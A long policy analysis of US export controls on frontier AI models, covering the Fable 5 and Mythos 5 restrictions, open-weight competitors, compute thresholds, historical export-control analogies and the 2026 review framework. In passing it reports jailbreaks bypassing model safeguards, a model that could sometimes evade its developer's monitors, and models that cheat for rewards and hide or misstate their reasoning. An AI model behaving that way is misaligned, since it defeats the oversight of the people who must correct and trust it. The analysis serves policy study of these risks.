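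Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers because it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). ITPro had described the exclusion of Britain's AI Security Institute as Anthropic's own choice. The request makes the exclusion look less like a purely commercial decision, and it is the clearest sign of the administration treating the two companies alike. The stated reason also fits the capability criterion, because better classifiers would not have secured any American network.

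No public report appears to describe a similar request to Google, xAI or Meta by early December, though all three have had some contact with the government's reviewers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta attended an August meeting about the review framework.

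The lack of reports is weak evidence that there were no requests, since the government conducts these reviews in private. An innocent explanation is also possible, since those companies may have released nothing that officials considered comparable to Mythos. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what the reviewers found.

### Foreign availability

Comparable American models raise a question of fairness. An export control may also fail to serve its purpose if a comparable foreign model exists, an issue export lawyers call foreign availability. Under Part 768 of the EAR, Commerce considers whether a foreign item is of comparable quality, whether buyers can get it from a source outside the United States, and whether there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

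The Export Control Reform Act requires a similar inquiry when the government identifies an emerging technology to control. Officials must take into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how controls would affect its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread to foreign countries

The Act also states as general policy that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when the item is widely available abroad. Lutnick relied on the Act's emerging-technology power in June, but Commerce does not appear to have published any analysis of these factors for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

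A comparable foreign model was already available for routine flaw-finding, since the open-weight Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable 5 on the Amazon tasks. Within days of the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released another open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Stamos told Hendrix that GLM-5.2 was only a few percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on several coding tests, though nobody had yet published tests of its security skills. Public evidence did not show that either model could match Mythos at the most dangerous work, long searches and exploit chains.

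A foreign factory may be able to make only ten machine tools a year, but anyone can copy a model's weights without limit. The scarce resource is the hardware to run them. GLM-5.2 is too large for an ordinary home computer, but Stamos says customers can run it very cheaply through cloud providers.

The effect on American development counts against an order as broad as the June one. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, cite a count by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. The count doesn't show how many are foreign nationals, since many may have become citizens or permanent residents. Still, a license requirement for foreign staff would slow down many of the people who build American models.

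The June order was very effective at cutting off Anthropic's two models, but it did nothing to stop foreigners from getting similar abilities elsewhere. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a control on a leading model can delay foreigners' use of AI for the hardest tasks, but only very slightly for tasks that open models can already do.

### Where controls can still reach open-weight models

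The EAR's exclusion for published technology covers open weights, and a Chinese laboratory's weights may never have been subject to American export rules.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that a developer or user cannot easily avoid. The chips needed to train and run large models are an obvious candidate, because the United States and its allies control much of the supply.

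The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose that target in its November rule on remote computing, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns them. BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if they meet reporting requirements.

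Such a control can delay a foreign developer's next model, but it does not affect the weights of Kimi K2.7 or GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that it causes even a delay, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

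The government can also restrict Chinese models at home. An annual defense bill directed the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, Lawfare notes. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Measures like these might protect American agencies from a model they distrust, but they would not stop a criminal abroad from using it to attack an American hospital.

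American open-weight models are a harder test of whether the government treats comparable models equally, because it could review them before publication. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration's framework exempts them. A hosted model with classifiers, monitoring and a shutoff switch can therefore face a review that an equally capable downloadable model avoids. The exemption does little harm while American open models are well behind the frontier, but when the two kinds of model are equally capable, it exempts the riskier one. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A review before publication would make them do so without cutting anyone off from models already in use.

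### Do restrictions discourage developers from disclosing risks?

Anthropic had warned the public about Mythos and urged the government to regulate it, and Sacks later used those warnings to defend the order. Stamos told Hendrix that Anthropic had partly created its own problem by "playing up Mythos" as far beyond every other model. Another developer might conclude it should say less. The Next Web points out that government testing is voluntary, so a company that finds dangerous abilities in its model could legally decline to submit it.

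OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 gives this worry some support. The company showed officials what the model could do, and the officials then asked it to limit the release. But the harm to OpenAI was modest, and a developer that hides a dangerous ability takes the larger risk that officials will learn of it after launch, as they learned of the Fable 5 bypass.

The order does not seem to have stopped developers from disclosing risks. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in adversarial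 tests. OpenAI still sold the model widely. After the order, Anthropic opened a program for researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks and promised to tell the government about significant ones.

Two large companies under close public attention are a poor guide to what a smaller one would do, and a risk that a developer keeps hidden leaves no public record. CAISI's files would be better evidence because they could show whether developers submitted fewer models after June, submitted them later, or rated more of them just below a threshold that might lead to restrictions.

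### Do customers move to models beyond American control?

A foreign company that loses access to an American model overnight has good reason to want one that the US government cannot cut off. Stamos expects companies, especially foreign ones, to keep at least an open-weight model as a backup. He says most businesses have no system for switching models automatically and have not tested what happens when they fall back on a weaker one. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, so few customers depended on it. He says withdrawing an established model such as Claude Opus 4.8 would have caused serious outages around the world.

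Graylin and Rosenwasser think the move away from American models has already begun. They cite an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's promise of borderless access to GLM-5.2, and a post in which the American defense contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". They say the timing of the foreign releases was no coincidence. The order could have affected how developers advertised these models or exactly when they released them, but not the decision to make them, because building and training such models takes far more than a day or two.

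Their usage figures are more substantial. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, since the second covers only the top models. More importantly, the rise began about a year and a half before the order, and low prices could explain much of it. OpenRouter's customers may also not be typical, since they chose a service that makes switching easy.

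These figures show that many customers are willing to use Chinese models, which makes the threat of switching credible, but not that the June order caused anyone to switch. A better test would compare foreign and American customers' spending on American models before and after June 12. If fear of export controls drove customers away, foreign spending should have fallen relative to American spending, most sharply among companies that had been using Fable 5. The developers and cloud companies have the billing records to make this comparison, but none appears to have published it.

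## Later and more capable models

By early November 2026, five months after the June order, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score compiled from many tests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Officials who restrict one AI model soon have to deal with its successors and with rival models that have caught up with it. How well the restriction works for these models depends on whether officials based it on a fixed level of capability, a comparison with the best model of the day, or a standard for safeguards.

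### Fixed and moving capability lines

A fixed capability line names a task, such as taking over a simulated company network, and covers every model that can do it. In April 2026, only Mythos Preview could complete the AI Security Institute's first full network attack. In December, the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported that the Chinese open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on three newer networks with stronger defenses. A line set at that first attack would now probably cover most new models from the leading developers, including one that anyone can download.

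As models improve, officials using a fixed capability threshold would have to license almost every new model or raise the threshold. They would have a good reason to raise it if defenders had fixed the weaknesses that models with this capability can exploit. If they raised it only because many models now had the capability, they would be admitting that the control had stopped working, while attacks remained as harmful as before.

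A threshold set relative to the frontier never covers more than a few models, but it stops restricting a model once newer ones surpass it, even if that model is still dangerous. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Yet in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) got it to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users, and the model used that code to find the flaw. It then built attacks that let a malicious web page read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

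Old models also become cheaper to use. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. An attack that only a well-funded group can afford this year may be within a petty criminal's budget next year, even if models do not improve.

The leading model also changes quickly. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5.2 held the record. If the government restricted only the leading model, the first developer to release a better one would become subject to the restriction and free its competitor from it.

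Officials would also have to decide whether unreleased models count when defining the frontier. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they sell. If officials counted those models, every model on the market would already be behind the frontier.

### How long a restriction can delay followers

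Suppose other developers trail the leader by six months, and the government restricts the leader's model on the day of its release. Foreign customers then go without the model's abilities for at most six months, because by then another developer will offer them an equivalent model. If the government acts two months after the release, they go without those abilities for at most four months after the restriction.

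Measured lags are close to this assumption. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap is longer for cyber skills. Barry estimates it at six to seven months, and the AI Security Institute at four to seven. The institute did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so its researchers think they slightly underestimated those models' maximum ability, and the true gap may be a little shorter.

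How far one model appears to trail another also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which could explain the difference. A government that relies on public tests to judge whether another model has matched a restricted one might therefore lift the restriction too early.

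All these estimates measure how long ago the best closed models were as capable as today's open models, so they don't show how soon open models will match today's best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) notes that on one general index in June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Fable 5 scored well above both. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. Mythos Preview had been such a large advance in April that other models might have needed much longer than usual to catch up.

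In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that Z.ai's next model could build complete exploits by itself. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. If the Commerce Department had kept its June control on Mythos 5, foreigners could have downloaded a model of comparable cyber ability about five months later.

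The six-month limit holds only if the restriction does not change how fast followers improve. The restriction could slow followers that have been distilling the leader's model, because they would lose their source of training data. But Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that earlier controls had the opposite effect by pushing Chinese companies to build cheaper, self-sufficient systems and give them away. Commerce lifted the order after eighteen days, so the record since June is too short to settle this.

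A restriction on a single American company may achieve even less, because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Dario Amodei (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Limiting foreigners' access to chips would not extend the delay much for users with modest needs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

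### How soon followers pass a compute threshold

A fixed training-compute threshold ages at a rate that officials can estimate in advance. Suppose a developer uses 1/*k* of the compute that the leader uses for its largest training run, and both developers' runs grow *g*-fold a year. If the leader reaches the threshold today, the follower reaches it after *t* years, where:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If the compute used in a developer's training runs grows fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current runs in two years, because its own runs will have grown by a factor of 16.

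Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts the actual growth at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. That figure covers all notable models, so the largest runs may have grown at a different rate. Future growth may be slower, because developers cannot keep expanding their largest runs much faster than the supply of chips grows. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table uses both rates.

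| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Time to reach the threshold at 4.3-fold growth | At 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-fourth | 11 months | 18 months |
| One-seventh | 16 months | 25 months |
| One-sixteenth | 23 months | 36 months |
| One-hundredth | 38 months | 60 months |

The second row roughly fits the United States and China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the leading developers in the two countries had computing power in that proportion, the Chinese developer would reach a given threshold at least 16 months after the American one.

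Yet the best Chinese open models trail by only about half that time in cyber ability, so a follower can acquire a dangerous ability long before it reaches the compute threshold. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's data, a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover xAI's Grok 4 but miss Kimi K2.5, which appeared six months later and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4, from July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, while Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, little more than a hundredth as many. The Grok figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

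The same threshold is already far below the frontier. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a government would have to require developers to report their figures. It would also have to define an operation. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and does not adjust for the precision of the arithmetic. A different convention could halve a model's total.

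### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States has tried fixed technical thresholds before. In the 1990s it controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules issued in January 1996, exporters could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a license, and machines of up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. Ordinary computers soon approached these speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

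Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. By then the civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years. Training compute growing 4.3-fold a year would increase 27-fold in a little over two years.

Congress had slowed the adjustments. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising the computer speed threshold for notifying the government of a sale. Lawmakers later shortened the wait to 60 days. At the historical rate of growth, the computing power used in AI training runs would double during a 180-day wait.

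Raising the number also did not stop countries from linking many slower, uncontrolled computers into a powerful one. In December 2000 GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, concluded in *Export Controls: System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* that controls on individual machines could not prevent this. An attacker can similarly combine several AI models that each fall below a capability line.

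The analogy is limited for hosted models because their developers can cut off access after a sale, which makes a mistaken approval easier to correct. A computer left the seller's control when it shipped, so officials had one chance to decide. But a developer can also change a hosted model's tools, computing budget or classifiers overnight, whereas a computer's rated speed stayed the same for years. A single classification before the first sale is therefore less useful for a hosted model than it was for a computer.

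### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the government readily approved mass-market encryption software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each added bit doubles that number. A fast enough computer can try every possible 40-bit key.

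*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, a January 1996 paper by Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, recommended keys of at least 75 bits, and at least 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years, to allow for faster computers. But the rules the government issued that December let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products later that year. In January 2000 it allowed exports of most consumer encryption with keys of any length after a technical review.

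Products weakened to comply with the export policy remained in use after it ended. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that attackers could still make many websites use export-grade encryption, and then break it, because the sites' operators had never removed support for it.

Open-weight models resemble encryption software because a foreign developer can publish a substitute that anyone may copy. Hosted frontier models resemble it less, because training one takes enormous computing power, whereas a few programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics. A developer can also replace the classifiers on a hosted model for every customer at once, so an obsolete export version need not remain in use.

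The restriction on encryption exports also had a different purpose, which was to keep foreigners' protection weak enough for American intelligence agencies to read their messages. A safeguard standard for AI models requires developers to make protection stronger. It has no equivalent of key length, because nobody can calculate how many hours of attack an extra classifier will withstand in the way a cryptographer can calculate how many guesses an extra bit adds.

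### Whether safeguards keep pace

The combined rule requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. If a successful attacker can do twice as much damage with each new generation of models, and the number of attackers stays the same, the share of attackers who succeed has to halve each generation to keep the expected harm constant. Testers also need about twice as many attempts to confirm each lower rate.

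Safeguards improved considerably in the year before the June order. Jailbreaks catalogued by one security group worked far less often on Fable 5 than on the two previous Claude models. But the failure rate has to fall as fast as the possible damage rises, and by November Anthropic's leaders no longer thought it had.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's disclosure that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of what Anthropic thinks more capable models need. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

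In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. He said the extra time was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

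The release pause is fairly strong evidence that safeguards were falling behind at one leading company, Anthropic, because delaying a product normally costs money. But Anthropic also had reasons to look careful, since it had just sold shares to the public and prominent critics had called it unsafe. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement.

Mills reported that more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

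Besides jailbreaks, the employees worried about the models' own behavior. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models cheat to earn rewards in training, and sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Such behavior could harm customers who have no bad intentions. The safeguard criterion does not cover it because that criterion concerns misuse by people. Barring foreigners would not help either if the model is just as hard to control when Americans use it.

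Some of the people Mills interviewed favor keeping frontier models inside the companies that develop them. Governments would then have no foreign hosted access to restrict, and the main export risk would be theft of the weights. Officials would have to judge the developer's computer security instead of its classifiers.

As an ability spreads from the leading model to its followers, it can reach users with much weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the AI Security Institute had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Strict safeguards on the first model therefore delay wider access to the ability but do not prevent it permanently.

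### Review dates, indexes, expiry and retesting

In a June essay, Amodei argued that AI moves much faster than political institutions. A restriction that stays in force until officials change it is likely to outlast the reasons for it. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights remained in the regulations for eighteen months after Commerce stopped enforcing the rule.

The table shows how different designs would have affected Mythos 5 if Commerce had restricted it for its capability on June 12 and had not lifted the order on June 30.

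| Design | Result by mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No end date | Still restricted |
| Review after six months | Officials reconsider on December 12, but the restriction continues if they do nothing |
| Automatic expiry after six months | Ends on December 12 unless officials renew it |
| Index tied to the best open-weight model | Ends once officials accept that Kimi K3.1 Pro is comparable |

A review date is the weakest of these protections, because officials who miss it face no consequence. With automatic expiry, the government must produce new evidence to keep the restriction. BIS's temporary holding series, 0Y521, already works somewhat like this, since its controls lapse after a year unless BIS extends them or moves the item to another entry. But followers have been catching up within about six months, so a year is too long for a frontier model, and three to six months would fit better.

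If restrictions expire automatically, a busy agency could let one lapse while the model still gives attackers a real advantage, or renew it out of habit. To guard against a premature lapse, officials could schedule a fresh comparison with other available models a month before the restriction ends. Requiring that comparison before each renewal would make habitual renewals less likely. Automatic expiry suits restrictions based on capability better than those based on weak safeguards, which do not improve with time alone.

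An index moves the threshold automatically, as the Diffusion Rule did by reference to open models, so regulators don't have to keep resetting it. The result depends heavily on the formula. If BIS had made its January 2025 threshold of 10^26 operations rise 4.3-fold a year, the threshold would have reached about 1.1 × 10^27 by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, the model with the largest known training run, would have fallen below it. At 2.5-fold growth, the threshold would have been about 4.5 × 10^26, less than half of Astra's total. An index based on past growth is therefore acceptable for choosing which models to test, but too unreliable for deciding which to restrict.

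Retesting suits hosted models best, because the developer keeps changing the product. Officials would retest a model whenever the developer trained a new version, weakened a safeguard, or gave the model new tools or substantially more computing time. A developer that strengthened its safeguards could request a retest to have a restriction lifted. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or every three months, whichever came first.

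A regular schedule is still necessary, because a newly published jailbreak can defeat safeguards that the developer has not changed. Developers could not reasonably wait for a full investigation after every small change, but repeating an existing test can be quick. The two Astra models' typical runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest network each took less than two days, although the institute had needed five months to build it. Test builders therefore have to work on the next generation's tests while still using the current ones.

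Amodei's proposals would give them some of that time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Two weeks is enough time to rerun existing tests but probably not to design new ones. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also proposed blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which would apply the combined rule to each new generation.

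## Who sets the criteria and whether they are published

Under a rule that requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, someone must decide how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are strong enough. In June 2026 several agencies shared that work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, was designing a test of models' cyber abilities. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, and BIS handled the license requirement. None had published a standard that a developer could use to check its own model.

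### How a criterion becomes a decision

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that the June order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. When lawmakers pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global reported. CAISI reportedly praised the model's safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with its evaluation supporting the order unless it had warned about the model's capability. Commerce does not appear to have published the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell which criterion it applied.

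Anthropic got almost no notice, and once the letter arrived it had to apply for a license or persuade Commerce to lift the requirement. BIS normally has up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. A wait that long could use up half of a frontier model's lead over the models behind it.

Few people outside Commerce can review such an order. A company can appeal a BIS decision, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler testified that they need not sign off on an "is informed" letter. Although the 2018 Act rules out most court review, a company can still argue in court that the bureau exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

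When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has to prove the case. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak, and nobody yet knows whether it gives attackers a serious new ability. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *H* the harm if it does and officials leave the model online, and *C* the cost of shutting the model off if it doesn't. Shutting it off does less expected damage when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

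*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times the cost of a restriction, officials should restrict exports when the chance of that harm is above 10%. A long restriction needs better evidence because it prevents less harm as rival models catch up and costs more as customers leave. Once the harm and the cost are equal, officials have to be more than 50% sure. The burden of proof can therefore be light for an order that lasts a few days, but it should increase with each extension.

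Capability and safeguards also call for different kinds of proof. The government should have to show that a model has a dangerous capability, because a developer can't prove that its model lacks one. The developer holds most of the evidence about safeguards, such as usage logs and its own test results, so officials can fairly ask for it. But the developer needs a stated target, such as safeguards that withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, because it can't prove that no jailbreak exists.

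### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Section 3 sets up a voluntary review of new models:

- The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and choose a threshold.
- A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
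- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Commerce therefore only advises on the framework's design, but through BIS it holds the export power that could be used against a developer who ignores the framework.

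The designation depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, and section 3 does not mention safeguards against misuse. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but could not hack a network would not be designated. Designation does not restrict a model, and nothing in the order lets the reviewers block a release.

The May testing agreements gave CAISI access to some companies' unreleased models, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nonetheless calls the later order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. The June change was to give an intelligence agency, rather than CAISI, the deciding test.

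Classifying the benchmark has some justification. If the NSA published its test problems, developers could train their models on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency considers most dangerous. But the agencies have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model passed the threshold without learning by how much.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers.

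Trump also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including BIS's power over exports. The June letter therefore did not violate the order. Even if it had, Anthropic could not have relied on the order in court, because Trump specified that it creates no enforceable rights.

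### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework and reportedly finished it early that month. The White House shared a high-level description with a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the review's parameters. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework.

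Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. He says the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and that developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. His main example is the limited release of GPT-5.6. A technology journalist had already drawn the same conclusion from that case in Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

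Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler testified in reply that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model, and that developers who stay outside the executive order's process now know this.

The White House denies that companies need its permission. The known cases are delays of a few weeks, almost all at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the administration has exempted open-weight models. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how officials have treated the most capable hosted models, but it overstates their control of the industry as a whole. A real licensing system would also normally give developers a written standard, a deadline, a decision with reasons and a right of appeal, and developers can't count on any of these now.

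As of October 13, the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what the public did not know about the framework, including which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then Trump had also announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among its other leaders (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders warned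 companies that they would not tolerate late reports or "inadequate corrective action", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

Clayton may also let AI companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have a body like this, but a federal agency must approve its rules. Without similar oversight, AI developers would set the criteria for their own products.

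### The questions from Congress

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked which technical evaluations Commerce had relied on and whether it had tested all models against the same standard. It also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the order and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether other developers would get similar letters. The members further asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They asked for answers by June 26.

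Kessler answered some of this in public testimony. He said that an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review, which explains how BIS handles such letters but not why Commerce could skip the process attached to the emerging-technology power, as the members had asked. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he also called the June controls a step toward objective standards for the whole government. When a member asked whether the administration would publish rules for the industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen." It is unclear whether Lutnick replied to the letter itself.

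Five Democratic senators sent nine broader questions to six senior officials on August 3, in a letter from the office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026). They asked who evaluates a model, under what legal authority, whether outside experts can take part, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk" and how they would treat developers with comparable models consistently. The senators requested an unclassified response within 30 days. It is also unclear whether they received one, but Conner's October list suggests that the public had not seen one by then.

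The senators' distinction is a good one, and officials could apply it through testing:

- **Isolated jailbreak:** Officials reproduce the jailbreak and find that other available tools can do the same task. They ask the developer for a patch and leave the model online.
- **Repairable flaw:** The jailbreak gives attackers a serious new ability, but the developer can block it without crippling ordinary use. New testers then spend a set time looking for another way to reach that ability and fail. A restriction is justified only until the repair passes.
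- **Unacceptable capability:** Testers keep finding new ways to reach the ability after each repair, and even rare failures could do enormous damage. Officials then have to limit the model to trusted users or keep it off the market.

Anthropic described the Fable 5 bypass as an isolated jailbreak. Sacks described it as much more serious, but the government still accepted a repair, so officials treated it as a repairable flaw. CAISI would have had to search hard for a replacement jailbreak to rule out an unacceptable capability, and outsiders do not know whether it conducted such a search.

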